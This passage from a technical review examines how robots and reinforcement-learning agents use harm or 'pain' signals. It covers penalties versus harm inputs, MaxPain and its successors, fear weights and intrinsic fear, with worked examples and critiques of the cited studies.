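where d is the distance to the stop and m is the width of the zone. The shoulder turns through 94 degrees, so each of its zones is 9.4 degrees wide. The signal jumps from 0 to 0.61 when the joint enters a zone, and it is 0.88 halfway in and 1 at the stop.

Robots need touch sensors to detect a blow from outside, because joint angles give little information about one. Kuehn and Haddadin (2016), in *An Artificial Robot Nervous System To Teach Robots How To Feel Pain*, modelled a skin two centimetres thick, with artificial nerve cells that respond to how deep, how fast, how hard and how often an object presses. For tests on a real arm, they replaced the modelled skin with a fingertip sensor that measures pressure and temperature.

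John, Tiwari and colleagues (2020), in *Self healable neuromorphic memtransistor elements for decentralized sensory signal processing in robotics*, built electronic skin components that become more sensitive after an injury. A fresh component did not reach its alarm level after about 50 weak pulses of 1 volt, but after a shock of 2.5 volts, it reached that level within 19 of the same pulses. The components also repair themselves. The researchers cut 20 of them with a knife, and 19 worked again after 24 hours.

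A robot can detect damage without a dedicated sensor by checking whether its body still behaves as expected. In *A brain-inspired robot pain model based on a spiking neural network* (Feng and Zeng, 2022), a Nao robot learned where its camera should see its hand for any position of its straight arm. The researchers then imitated a fracture by bending the elbow, which the software treated as rigid. The hand appeared in the wrong place, and this mismatch served as the harm signal. The method could detect kinds of damage that the designers did not anticipate, although a camera knocked out of position would presumably trigger the same signal.

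### Reflexes and learned alarms

Kuehn and Haddadin's robot has a fixed withdrawal reflex with four levels. It does not learn, although the paper's title uses the word "teach". The researchers set the thresholds and the strength of each reaction by hand. The arm resists a soft touch and continues its task. For light pain, it retracts smoothly and returns afterwards, and for moderate pain it retracts faster and further. For severe pain, it stops the task and supports only its own weight until a person intervenes. When the fingertip touched a cup of boiling water, every joint moved by 5 degrees and the arm waited four seconds before recovering.

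A reflex works the first time without training, which is an advantage on hardware. But it starts only after contact, and the arm then returns to the position where something hit it. A corridor robot with such a reflex would back away from the shelf after a collision and take the short route again on its next trip.

Other systems learn to respond before harm occurs. John and colleagues paired a harm signal with the pattern of touch readings from a very sharp pencil tip. After three repetitions, the pattern alone produced a strong response, while the patterns for blunter tips did not. In a demonstration on a robotic arm, this kind of association triggered an escape movement. Feng and Zeng's robot saw a black object whenever it suffered a simulated injury. Connections between the artificial neurons for the object and those for pain grew stronger because the neurons fired close together in time.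 The robot later moved away when the object approached, even without an injury.

The robot here learns when to react. Feng and Zeng write that the movement itself was "artificially set by us", and they name learning it by trial and error as a next step. They also say they have not yet verified the model's robustness outside the specific conditions they designed. A robot can learn for itself how to move with less damage only if the harm signal is used in reinforcement learning.

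### Penalty or input

Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues simulated the Nao arm with only a shoulder and an elbow, moving in a plane. The arm had to bring its hand within 10 mm of a target. The policy network received the target's coordinates and the two joint angles, and it chose how far to turn each joint. The researchers trained it under four conditions:

- **Reward only:** 10 points for reaching the target and nothing otherwise.
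- **Penalty:** the same reward, minus up to 0.1 points per step in proportion to the harm signal.
- **Harm input:** the reward alone, with the harm signals of both joints as two extra inputs to the network.
- **Both:** the penalty and the extra inputs together.

Training consisted of 20 passes through the same 1,000 targets. The researchers first used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and mutates the best candidates, to search for good learning rates, network sizes and other settings. They ran a separate search for each condition, with 50 generations of 32 candidates. They then took the four best settings per condition, trained each from ten random starting points, and tested the arms on 1,000 new targets.

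The averages below include figures from a follow-up paper by the same researchers, discussed later. Sensed harm is the sum of the signals from both joints over an attempt of at most ten steps, so its maximum is 20. Each training total is the sum of the test results from successive passes, so a slow learner gets a high total.

| Condition | Final error | Error, training total | Final sensed harm | Sensed harm, training total |
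|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 39 mm | 1.17 m | 3.9 | 95 |
| Penalty | 36 mm | 1.69 m | 4.9 | 143 |
| Harm input | 27 mm | 1.15 m | 3.1 | 92 |
| Both | 35 mm | 1.39 m | 4.7 | 121 |

The penalty raised the total error during training by 44% and the total sensed harm by 50%. Adding the harm input to the penalty offset part of these increases. Arms with the harm input and no penalty had the best average in every column, but they still missed by more than the permitted 10 mm on average.

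### How far the conclusion holds

Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that punishment, at least as designers typically use it, "may be detrimental in all relevant metrics". Their data support this for the training period, when the penalised arms had significantly larger errors, more sensed harm and slightly longer movements than the arms trained on reward alone. On a physical robot, the extra harm would mean extra wear.

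After training, the penalised arms did not differ significantly from the reward-only arms on any of the three measures, and their average error was slightly smaller. Their sensed harm was 23% higher, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 17% less harm to 62% more, so the experiment does not show whether the penalty made the trained robot more or less careful.

The advantage of the harm input is also less certain than it looks in the table. Final error was 31% lower with the input than with reward alone, but if the input had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The difference between the input and the penalty is clearer, because the arms with the input ended with significantly less sensed harm than the penalised arms.

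Caution doesn't explain this result, because an arm that senses harm but loses no points for it has no reason to avoid it. The harm input also contains no new information, since the software computes it from joint angles that the network already receives. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the extra inputs help the network to tell similar positions apart. If so, inputs that marked the middle of each joint's range might also have helped, but the study didn't test this. A pressure sensor would give the network information that it can't get from joint angles.

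The penalty was unlikely to make the arm careful. The genetic algorithm chose between penalties of 0.1 and 1 and among rewards of 1, 10 and 100, and its best settings combined a penalty of 0.1 with a reward of 10. The researchers interpret the choice of the smaller penalty as a sign that punishment does damage. But the algorithm judged settings only by the distance between hand and target, so a stronger penalty would not have scored better for sparing the joints.

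The best settings for the penalised arm include a discount factor of 0.887, so reaching the target one step later reduces the reward from 10 to 8.87, a loss of 1.13 points. The penalty for a step with both joints at their stops is only 0.1. The arm therefore gains little by taking a longer route to protect its joints.

The arm often cannot reach a target without putting a joint in a harm zone, because its elbow bends in only one direction and each reachable point corresponds to a single pair of joint angles. If the required angles were spread evenly over their ranges, about 36% of targets would put at least one joint in a harm zone. For those targets, apart from the small leeway given by the 10 mm tolerance, the arm could avoid harm only by failing at the task. An arm with a spare joint could reach the same point in several postures, so it would be a fairer test of whether a penalty teaches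 a robot to choose the less harmful one.

### Learning only from good surprises

The slower learning may also be related to the algorithm, the *continuous actor-critic learning automaton* (CACLA). It trains two networks: a critic, which estimates the value of each state, and an actor, which is the policy. During training, the arm performs the movement the actor outputs plus a random deviation. If the temporal-difference error δ is positive, the algorithm shifts the actor's output towards the movement the arm made. If δ is negative, it corrects only the critic, because moving away from a bad action does not guarantee a better one.

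Suppose the critic estimates a value of zero everywhere and the shoulder turns into its harm zone. The penalty is half of 0.1 × 0.61, or about 0.03, so δ = −0.03. The critic lowers its estimate, but the actor would choose the same movement again. The arm learns to avoid the zone only after a random deviation leads to a better result than the critic now estimates. If the critic now estimates −0.2 inside the zone and 0 outside it, a movement out of the zone yields δ = 0 + 0.887 × 0 − (−0.2) = 0.2, and the algorithm reinforces that movement.

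The actor can therefore learn from penalties only indirectly, through relief. This could interfere with reaching, because leaving the zone produces a positive surprise even when the target requires a joint to be there. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues did not test this explanation or repeat the comparison with an algorithm that makes penalised actions less likely, so their result may depend as much on CACLA as on penalties.

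### A smoother penalty

In their follow-up, *The effects on adaptive behaviour of negatively valenced signals in reinforcement learning*, Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter kept the arm and the algorithm but tried four shapes for the signal: one that appears only at the stop itself, one that rises in a straight line, the original curve with its jump, and a curve they describe as smooth.

All four penalties slowed learning. Total error during training was higher than with reward alone, by between 16% (the straight line) and 71% (the smooth curve). After training, however, the arms given the smooth penalty performed best of the four, with an average error of 24 mm. Their sensed harm was 1.7, less than half the 3.6 of arms that received the smooth signal as an input, a significant difference. With the original curve, the arms that received the signal as an input had sensed less harm than the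 penalised arms.

Arms trained with smooth penalties thus learned slowly but ended up careful, at least compared with the arms that only sensed the signal. Adding the sensed signal to the penalty roughly doubled the average error, to 50 mm, so the extra input does not reliably correct the problems a penalty causes. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues report that, after training, none of the arms differed significantly from those trained on reward alone. They advise designers to use punishment "prudently", which is milder than their earlier advice. They also note that the most common kind of penalty is the signal that appears only at the stop, although it did worst on almost every measure.

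### An arm that learned faster with a penalty

An earlier experiment found the opposite effect on learning speed. In *Implementation of nSARSA with function approximation in its two stages*, Tamosiunaite, Wörgötter and Asfour (2008) simulated an arm with four joint angles that had to touch a ball in three-dimensional space. The arm earned up to 1 point for touching the ball and less for moving closer. The penalty began in the last twentieth of each angle's range and rose linearly to a maximum at the limit. The researchers tried maximum penalties from 1 to 100, repeated each experiment 50 times, and measured the 100 attempts that followed 20 practice attempts.

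Arms with a penalty generally reached the ball more often and in fewer steps than arms without one, and their results varied much less. Maximum penalties of about 35 to 75 worked best. With a penalty of 35 and a second penalty for moving away from the ball, the arm succeeded in about 90% of attempts and needed 13 or 14 steps on average.

One reason is that the penalty corrected a fault in the rest of the reward. The points for getting closer repeatedly drew the arm towards angles it could not pass, and the penalty turned it back. The Nao arm's reward had no such fault because it gave no points for getting closer.

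The learning algorithm also responded to penalties directly. It kept two values for each angle, one for increasing the angle and one for decreasing it, and the arm moved in the direction with the higher value. If the values were 0.5 for increasing and 0.2 for decreasing, the arm would increase the angle. A penalty that lowered the 0.5 to −3 would immediately reverse the movement, whereas CACLA would have left the policy unchanged.

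The penalties also differed in size. The best ones here were 35 to 75 times the largest reward, whereas the Nao arm's maximum penalty was a hundredth of its reward. Because the two experiments differ in reward, algorithm and penalty, it is unclear which of these caused the different results.

Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues call the earlier result a "lucky" case because Tamosiunaite and colleagues did not tune their settings systematically and trained each arm with a single start and target. The second point is fair, since learning to reach one target is much easier than learning to reach any of a thousand. But luck is a poor explanation for an improvement that appeared over a wide range of penalties, with 50 repetitions each. Tamosiunaite and colleagues also got similar results when they moved the target and when they swapped it with the starting position. But they measured only success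 and speed, not how long the joints spent near their limits, so their experiment does not show that the faster learners were gentler.

There is little direct evidence on whether to penalise a harm signal or supply it as an input. Both comparisons by Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues used one algorithm on the same simulated two-joint arm, and the signal duplicated information the network already received. The results suggest that a penalty can slow learning and add to the harm done during it, but they do not justify dropping penalties from robots in general.

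### Whether one number confuses the robot

Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues suggest a more fundamental reason for the slow learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds rewards and penalties into one number, so it can't distinguish a reward of 100 with a penalty of 90 from a reward of 10. They suspect this ambiguity makes the problem harder, and they cite evidence that the brain processes reward and punishment along partly separate pathways.

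This ambiguity can arise, but it did not with the settings the genetic algorithm selected. With a reward of 10 and a penalty of at most 0.1, a step that reached the target scored between 9.9 and 10, and every other step scored between −0.1 and 0. These ranges do not overlap, so the score always showed whether the arm had succeeded. The network also received the joint angles, from which it could compute how close each joint was to its stop.

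A robot can be right to treat two outcomes with the same total alike. If a penalty of 90 points correctly reflects the harm, a gain of 100 with that harm is worth the same as a gain of 10 without it. The lost information matters when the penalty is wrong or changes later, because the robot can't tell from a total of 10 how much harm went into it. A robot that keeps a separate forecast of harm avoids this problem.

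## Learning about pain separately from reward

Suppose the corridor robot predicts the ordinary reward and the number of collisions separately for each route. For the short route, it predicts 9 points and 0.02 collisions per trip. If the designer raises the penalty from 50 points per collision to 150, the robot can recalculate the short route's total as 6 instead of 8 and switch to the long route before its next trip. A robot that had learned only the total of 8 would need new collisions to detect the change.

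Researchers who separate the two forecasts usually give another reason. Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, argue that when reward and punishment share one signal, later gains can outweigh early losses. That is acceptable for points in a game. But damage to an animal or a robot can build up until it breaks, and then the later gains never come. A separate forecast of harm, or *pain value*, stays the same however large the rewards become. (The name implies no feeling.)

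Separation alone doesn't make the memory of harm last longer, though. Suppose the robot values the short route at 9 points before its first collision and corrects its estimates by a tenth of each error. A collision with a 50-point penalty lowers the estimate to 4. Nine uneventful short trips bring it back above 7, and the robot prefers the short route again. A robot that estimates reward and collisions separately keeps its reward estimate at 9 and raises its collision estimate from 0 to 0.1. After nine uneventful trips, the collision estimate has shrunk to 0.039. Multiplied by the 50-point penalty, that subtracts 1.9 points from the route's value, leaving it just above 7.

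For any fixed policy, the forecast reward minus the forecast harm equals the forecast of reward minus harm. As long as the penalty stays the same, a robot that forecasts the two separately will behave differently from one that forecasts them together only if it learns or combines its forecasts by different rules. Balkenius and Winberg (2008) took this approach early on in *Fast Learning in an Actor-Critic Architecture with Reward and Punishment*. They added a third module, Punish, to the usual actor and critic to learn which actions to avoid. The combination beat ordinary actor-critic learning and Q-learning on every maze tested.

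### Forecasting the worst the robot could do

Elfwing and Seymour (2017), in *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots*, start from the problem that Q-learning's best-case predictions don't always lead to the safest behaviour, as in the cliff-walking task used in teaching. Their algorithm, MaxPain, learns "what not to do" in parallel with what to do.

It first splits each reward R into a gain, r = max(R, 0), and a pain, p = −min(R, 0), so that both are positive numbers or zero. It then updates two values for the action a that the robot took in state s:

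Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

P(s, a) ← P(s, a) + α[p + γ max P(s′, a′) − P(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate, and each maximum is over the next action a′. The two rules look alike, but they make opposite assumptions about the future. The first assumes that the robot will next do the most rewarding thing, and the second that it will do the most painful thing. To choose an action, the robot scales the two values and combines them, for example as

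wQ(s, a) − (1 − w)P(s, a)

with a weight w between 0 and 1.

Wang and Uchibe (2024), in *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy*, demonstrate the effect in a maze of nine by nine squares, where driving into a wall costs 0.1 points and γ is 0.9. With a best-case forecast, the expected harm was zero in every square, because a robot can always choose not to hit the wall. The worst-case forecast was 1 beside a wall, since the robot could go on driving into it forever:

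0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + … = 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1

The worst-case forecast was 0.9 one square further away and 0.81 in the safest squares. The robot can therefore use it to work out which way leads away from danger. With the best-case forecast, the robot gets no warning until it is about to hit something.

In the same maze, Wang and Uchibe then trained one robot of each kind by trial and error, with no reward for reaching the goal. The best-case learner wandered at random throughout. The worst-case learner was soon reaching the goal quickly, but later found two safe squares and spent long periods there, much like the beginner that stands still in the corridor.

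Elfwing and Seymour also tested MaxPain with rewards, in a grid world and in a delayed version of *mountain car*, a standard task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They report that early exploration and learning improved substantially and that behaviour became much safer. The early improvement could matter for physical robots, which would do themselves the most damage early in training, although these benchmarks are far simpler than controlling a robot with cameras and motors.

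### A ledge that looks deadly

MaxPain's pain value is accurate only for a robot that does the most harmful thing at every later step. Suppose a robot drives along a straight ledge, where a fall costs 100 points and ends the episode. It can move in four directions and always goes where it steers, so if it is competent it never falls. The forecast harm depends heavily on what the algorithm assumes about later actions (with γ = 0.9 and plenty of floor behind the ledge):

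| Assumed later actions | At the edge | One step back | Two steps back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the least harmful | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% least harmful, 10% most harmful | 11 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| All four equally likely | 58 | 30 | 16 |
| Always the most harmful | 100 | 90 | 81 |

With the worst-case rule, the edge gets a forecast of 100, the same as a spot from which the robot is certain to fall at the next step. The rule can't tell a manageable ledge from a hopeless position. In the corridor it would not even separate the two routes, because the robot could steer into a wall on either of them. (Assuming the worst about chance events, which the robot doesn't choose, is a different idea and comes up in a later section.)

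Psychologists have used a milder form of the same assumption to model a disorder. Mahajan (2025), in *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines*, recounts work by Zorowitz and colleagues on anxiety, which used a rule that blends the best and worst next actions:

V(s′) = (1 − β) max Q(s′, a′) + β min Q(s′, a′)

The table's second row corresponds to β = 0.1. A high β means the agent believes its future attempts to avoid danger will fail, and in the model this belief alone spreads fear to situations far from the threat. MaxPain calculates its pain value as if β were 1, the strongest form of this belief.

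MaxPain never chooses an action by the pain value alone, and the pain value does rank actions sensibly. At the edge, P is 100 for driving off, 90 for carrying on along the ledge and 81 for turning away from it. But these values are exaggerated, which still distorts the choice. Suppose a goal worth 10 points is three moves away along the ledge and five moves away by a path further back. Q is then 8.1 for carrying on and 6.6 for turning away, and the robot stays on the ledge only if w is above about 0.85. If the pain value were an accurate forecast for a competent robot, it would be zero on both paths, and any positive w would keep the robot on the ledge. The designer can therefore compensate for the pessimism by adjusting w, but has to find a value that suits the ledge without making the robot careless elsewhere.

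### Deep MaxPain in simulated mazes

Deep MaxPain, which Wang, Elfwing and Uchibe introduced in 2018, learns the two values with neural networks and combines two policies instead of two values:

π = wπ₊ + (1 − w)π₋

The policy π₊ favours actions with a high Q, and π₋ favours actions with a low P. In the robot experiments that Wang and Uchibe describe, w is either 0 or 1, so the robot follows only one policy at a time. At each moment it compares the reward and the pain it expects from its current state, and follows π₊ if the expected reward is larger or π₋ if the expected pain is larger.

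The size of the worst-case pain forecast therefore affects which policy is in control. Reaching the goal earned 5 points of reward and a collision gave 0.5 points of pain, with a discount factor of 0.99 for reward and 0.9 for pain. If collisions don't end the episode, the worst-case pain beside a wall is 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5, as much as the goal itself. One step away from the wall, it is 4.5, and the goal-seeking policy takes over only within about ten moves of the goal. Three steps away, that policy takes over within about 30 moves. Discounting pain more heavily thus limits how far from a wall the robot avoids it, which partly solves the ledge problem. But the pain-avoiding policy would still control a robot in a narrow doorway far from its goal.

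Wang and Uchibe's 2024 algorithm, softDMP, replaces the maximum in the pain update with an adjustable average over the n available actions:

M = (1/η) log[(1/n) Σ exp(ηP(s′, a′))]

η sets how strongly the average, M, weights the worst action. For two actions with pains of 0 and 1, M approaches 0.5 as η approaches zero, is 0.62 at η = 1 and 0.93 at η = 10, and approaches 1 as η grows. The reward update uses the same averaging method.

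The second change concerns data. Like many learners, Deep MaxPain stores its experiences and trains on them repeatedly. As the robot gets better at avoiding walls, fewer of those experiences involve pain, so the pain network runs short of relevant examples. softDMP keeps two stores. It compares how likely a pain-seeking policy and the goal-seeking policy would each have been to take the action:

D = π(pain-seeking) / [π(pain-seeking) + π(goal-seeking)]

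If the probabilities are 60% and 20%, D is 0.75, so the experience goes into the pain store with a probability of 75%.

Wang and Uchibe tested the methods in three mazes on a simulated Turtlebot3, a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner. Averaged over five trials per maze, softDMP took fewer steps and had fewer collisions than Deep MaxPain. It also beat a standard deep Q-network, which learns one summed value. Using two stores worked better than using one in most cases, but in the most complex maze, one store led to fewer collisions and two led to shorter paths.

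These results support gentler pain forecasts less strongly than they first appear to. M is at most log(n)/η below the worst case. With the robot's five actions, that limit is 0.0016 points at η = 1,000, the best setting for the two-store version in two of the mazes. The penalty for a collision was 0.5 points, so at that setting the robot still forecast almost the worst case. In the third maze the best setting was η = 100, where the difference is at most 0.016 points.

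Another result weakens the case for learning separate values for pain and reward. A learner with a single summed value that averaged equally over all next actions avoided collisions very well in two of the three mazes. Wang and Uchibe's explanation is that a learner using best-case forecasts favours the shortest path whatever the danger, one using worst-case forecasts favours the safest places too much, and one using the plain average falls between them. If that is right, much of the safety comes from what the forecast assumes about later mistakes, and a robot can get that safety without separating pain from reward.

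### Weighting pain by what the robot would do

Wang and Uchibe (2026), in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, let the two learners influence each other during training and not only when the robot picks an action. In their algorithm, klDMP, the pain update weights each next action by its probability under the goal-seeking policy:

P(s, a) moves towards p + (γ/η) log Σ π₊(a′ | s′) exp(ηP(s′, a′))

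Similarly, the reward update weights actions by the pain-avoiding policy. This weighting seems to directly address the ledge problem, because a goal-seeking policy that never drives off the edge gives that action almost zero weight.

In a grid world, however, the pure version had the opposite problem. Early in training, the goal-seeking policy became too confident, the pain values failed to spread, and the agent took shortcuts without doing enough to avoid the walls. Wang and Uchibe corrected this by mixing the weights with equal weights for all actions. Making the equal weights 30% to 60% of the mix gave the best balance between short paths and few collisions.

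The best settings found on the simulated Turtlebot3 were η = 1,000 and a 60% share. With five actions, every action then has a weight of at least 0.12. At that η, a weight of 0.12 lowers the contribution of the most painful action by only about 0.002 points. The version that performed best on the robot therefore forecasts pain almost exactly as MaxPain does, and still forecasts severe pain at the ledge.

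The deep Q-network had the longest paths and the most collisions. The single-value learner with plain averaging collided less but took longer routes. klDMP had competitive path lengths and steadier collision rates than softDMP, although it learned slightly more slowly at the start. Wang and Uchibe suggest that the exchange between the learners may have stabilised training. They tuned klDMP on these tasks but ran softDMP at η = 10,000, although its best settings in 2024 were between 10 and 1,000. The comparison may therefore understate how well softDMP can perform.

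None of these algorithms guarantees a limit on harm. Wang and Uchibe write that constrained methods aim to prevent failures, while their own method learns from collisions. All the robot tests took place in simulation.

### A push towards withdrawal

The pain value used by Mahajan and colleagues does not assume any mistakes. It follows what the agent actually does:

V_p(s) ← V_p(s) + α[p + γV_p(s′) − V_p(s)]

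On the ledge, this forecast of pain starts high if the agent often falls at first. It shrinks as the agent learns to stay on, and painless experience can erase it, but larger rewards can't.

The model borrows a distinction from psychology. An *instrumental* action is one that an animal has learned from its consequences, whereas a *Pavlovian* reaction, such as pulling back from something associated with pain, occurs whether or not it helps. In the model, an ordinary Q-learner handles the instrumental side, with pain already subtracted from its reward. The pain value then gives an extra push to a preset withdrawal action in each state. The score is

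(1 − ω)Q(s, a) + ωV_p(s) for the withdrawal action

(1 − ω)Q(s, a) for every other action

and the agent usually, though not always, takes the action with the highest score. Suppose Q is 0.6 for advancing and 0.4 for withdrawing, and V_p is 0.5. With a fear weight ω of 0.1, advancing scores 0.54 and withdrawing 0.41. At ω = 0.5 the scores are 0.3 and 0.45, so the agent tends to withdraw.

Mahajan and colleagues tested this in a grid world with a reward of 1 at the goal and a loss of 0.1 in each painful square. One move in ten went sideways by chance. They measured safety by the total pain over 1,000 episodes of learning and efficiency by the total number of steps. At ω = 0.5 the agent suffered less pain than an agent without the push, but it needed more steps. At ω = 0.9 it did badly on both measures. An episode ended only at the goal, so an agent that kept retreating stayed in the grid longer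 and had more chances to slip into a painful square.

A fixed weight thus makes the agent either too bold at the beginning or too timid later. Mahajan and colleagues therefore tied ω to how surprising recent outcomes had been. The agent keeps a running average Ω of the size of its temporal-difference errors, whatever their sign, and sets

ω = min(κΩ, 1)

with κ = 6.5 in this maze. When its forecasts are poor, ω is high and the agent withdraws readily. As they improve, ω falls. This agent was almost as safe as the one with ω fixed at 0.5 and needed far fewer steps.

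The weight settled at 0.42 instead of zero because the agent kept slipping sideways, so its predictions were still off by about 0.065 points on average. Ω reflects both chance and ignorance, so an agent in a noisy place stays fearful even when it has nothing left to learn. An unexpectedly large reward also raises Ω, which makes the agent more likely to withdraw.

Mahajan and colleagues claim only that some setting of the adjustable weight eases the conflict between safety and efficiency. They searched for a good setting in each maze, but their main comparison included only the fixed weights 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. A fixed weight chosen with the same care might have performed more like the adjustable one. In a second maze, with three routes that differed in painfulness, raising the fixed weight kept improving safety up to 0.7, so the best fixed weight varies between environments.

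Two details matter for using this on a robot. In the grid worlds, Ω starts at zero, so nothing pushes the agent to withdraw until something has surprised it. The agent must also start out knowing how to withdraw. Mahajan and colleagues pre-trained it to do this in the same maze with only the punishments present, as a stand-in for evolution. A robot would have to get this knowledge from a simulator or a designer, or learn it through collisions that aren't included in the 1,000 episodes.

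They also concede that a single learner with a heavier penalty might behave similarly, and they don't argue that a separate fear system is necessary. For animals, they favour the separate system partly because its location in the brain is well known, but that reason doesn't apply to robots.

### The reward that a fearful agent never finds

Constant fear can do more than slow an agent down. Mahajan and colleagues built a T-shaped maze with a reward of 0.1 at the end of the left arm and 1 at the end of the right. The path to the larger reward crosses a painful patch that carries a penalty of at least 0.5. After discounting, the right arm is slightly better, and an agent without the push towards withdrawal chose the two arms about equally often.

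Agents with a stronger fixed push went right less often, because an agent learns the route to a distant reward backwards. On its first visit to the reward, it learns only that the last step was worth taking. On later visits it learns the value of earlier steps, one at a time, back to the junction. An agent that usually turns round at the painful patch rarely reaches the large reward, so it learns little at the junction about that reward's value. Its instrumental learner then also rates the left arm higher, because the left arm's reward is the only one it knows well. Removing the fear would not immediately change the agent's choice, because it would first have to explore the right arm again.

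The agent's data show no benefit because it left too early, which is the reverse of the problem in which a robot's data show no danger because it happened not to collide. A fear weight that falls with experience should help if it falls while the agent is still exploring.

Whether the agent is wrong to turn left depends on how well the penalty reflects the damage. If 0.5 is accurate, the agent gives up a slightly better outcome for nothing. If the damage is worse than that, or accumulates over many trips, the smaller reward may be the better choice. Mahajan and colleagues present the behaviour partly as a strength, since refusing to accept immediate harm in exchange for later gains acts as a soft limit on losses. But unlike the constraints described earlier, this limit has no stated value, so a designer cannot tell directly how much harm it permits.

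### A test with 28 people

To test whether people adjust their caution in this way, Mahajan and colleagues had 28 healthy volunteers reach for jellyfish in virtual reality. On each of 240 trials, the volunteer either touched the jellyfish or pulled back, and then might receive a painful electric shock. The jellyfish came in four colours. For two of them, the right choice prevented the shock 80% of the time in all trials. For the other two, the chance of a shock during the first half of the trials was 50% whatever the volunteer did, but during the second half the right choice prevented it 80% of the time.

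The volunteers received 89 shocks on average, compared with 120 expected from guessing. Direct measures of their choices and reaction times showed no statistically significant effect of the predicted kind. Support for the prediction comes from fitting models to the data. A model with an adjustable fear weight predicted the volunteers' behaviour better than one with a fixed weight, and the fitted weight fell over the session. But uncertainty only decreased, so the experiment can't clearly separate a response to uncertainty from other changes over time, such as growing used to the task. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter test would also make some outcomes less certain in the second half.

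The experiment is at most a reason to try the idea in robots. It suggests that people may relax their caution as outcomes become predictable, but it did not measure whether this made them safer than a fixed level of caution would have. Each trial was also a single choice between two movements, whereas a robot in a corridor makes a long series of choices, and damage from one can persist into the next.

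## Predicting danger and blocking or discouraging the action

A pain value adds up all the harm that may follow from a state. A robot can also learn to predict something narrower, the probability of a catastrophe within the next few steps. Designers can subtract this probability from the reward, so that the robot learns to keep away from danger, or use it to check each action before it reaches the motors and replace any that looks dangerous.

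Researchers describe several of these systems as giving a robot "fear". The word refers to a different quantity in each algorithm.

### Dangers that a well-trained robot forgets

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) addresses a failure of deep Q-networks. Like Deep MaxPain, these networks train on stored experiences and get fewer examples of harm as they improve. Old crashes eventually drop out of the store, and keeping every experience helps little, because crashes become a tiny share of the samples. A single neural network estimates values for all states, so training on safe states also shifts the estimates for dangerous ones. Eventually the policy drifts back and the robot crashes again. Lipton and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians periodically to remember not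 to. A larger penalty doesn't solve the problem, because later training erases its effect too.

Their remedy, *intrinsic fear*, is a second network F that estimates the probability of a catastrophe within k steps. After each catastrophe, the algorithm puts the k states before it into a danger store. Other states go into a safe store. The second network trains on batches drawn half from each store, so examples of danger never become rare. The target towards which the algorithm corrects Q(s, a) becomes

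y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

"Fear" here means the output of F, and the fear factor λ sets how many points the algorithm subtracts for it. The algorithm raises λ gradually from zero, because an agent early in training fails so quickly that nearly every state looks dangerous.

Suppose all collisions on the corridor's short route happen at one corner, the robot records its state once a second, and k is 3. In 1,000 short trips, the 20 collisions put 60 states into the danger store, all from the approach to the corner. The other 9,940 states go into the safe store, and 2,940 of them come from the same approach. The approach makes up all of the danger half of a batch and about 30% of the safe half. The best-fitting output for states on the approach is 1 / (1 + 0.30) = 0.77, although the real chance of a collision is 0.02.

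The inflated warning makes the robot cautious, but it also makes λ hard to interpret. At λ = 1, the robot loses 0.77 points in each of the three seconds before the corner, which lowers the short route's score from 9 points to 6.7, below the long route's 7. With an accurate forecast, the robot would lose only 0.06 points in total, and λ would have to exceed 33 to change its choice. The output also depends on what else the robot has done. If the store also includes 1,000 trips on the long route, the output at the corner rises to 0.93, though the corner is no more dangerous.

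Lipton and colleagues prove that adding the fear penalty reduces reward only slightly if the best policy already stays away from danger. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best policy under the original rewards spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states. The best policy with the penalty included then earns at most λε less of the original reward per step. This is because the original policy would lose at most λε to the penalty, the new policy scores at least as well with the penalty included, and removing the penalty can only raise the new policy's score. This guarantee is weak in the corridor, where the best policy under the original rewards spends three seconds in every ten near the corner. Lipton and colleagues also prove that the loss from errors in F shrinks as the number of training examples grows.

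### What the fear model needs to have seen

Lipton and colleagues compared deep Q-networks with and without fear. On a one-dimensional toy problem called Adventure Seeker, every network with fear stopped having catastrophes within 14 runs, while the ordinary networks kept having them. When balancing a pole on a cart, ordinary networks typically had 4,000 to 5,000 catastrophes, while some networks with fear had only a few hundred over millions of steps. Replaying failures more often did not improve the ordinary network.

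The results on Atari games, where each lost life counted as a catastrophe, were more mixed. Fear raised the score and reduced lost lives in Asteroids, and the improvement was largest in Freeway. In Seaquest, learners with fear scored more but lost about as many lives. They seem to have lost fewer early on and then accepted more losses for more points. Fear is a penalty, like the one for collisions, so a large enough reward can outweigh it.

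The usefulness of F's warnings depends heavily on k. In unsuccessful runs of the pole task, F gave a probability above 0.5 only in the last five steps, when it was too late to save the pole. Raising k to 20 gave an earlier and more gradual warning. But if k is too large, every state looks dangerous.

Even a few hundred catastrophes would be far too many for a physical robot. Intrinsic fear keeps a robot from endlessly repeating known mistakes, but F starts with no examples of danger, and the designer needs a way to recognise a catastrophe when it happens. Lipton and colleagues also expect the method to fail where a single action can cause a catastrophe from any state, because F would then have no warning signs to detect.

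### Striking out an action for good

*On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability* (Ameloot, 2016) describes A-learning, an algorithm that forbids dangerous actions instead of penalizing them. It uses no rewards, only a yes-or-no signal for harm. Every action is available at first. When an action leads to a harm signal, the algorithm permanently forbids that action for the features the agent observed at the time, such as "shelf on the left". It also forbids actions that lead to a state with no permitted actions left, so the prohibitions spread backwards from dead ends.

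Ameloot motivates this with a choice between two actions. One always earns 1 point. The other earns 5 points on each of the first 800 tries, loses 10 on each of the next 800, and keeps alternating. In a simulation, a Q-learner corrected its estimates by a quarter of each error, and its estimate of the second action's value kept swinging between high and low. A-learning permanently rules out the second action at its first harm signal. Shrinking the Q-learner's corrections over time would steady its estimates, but the agent would adapt less and less to anything new.

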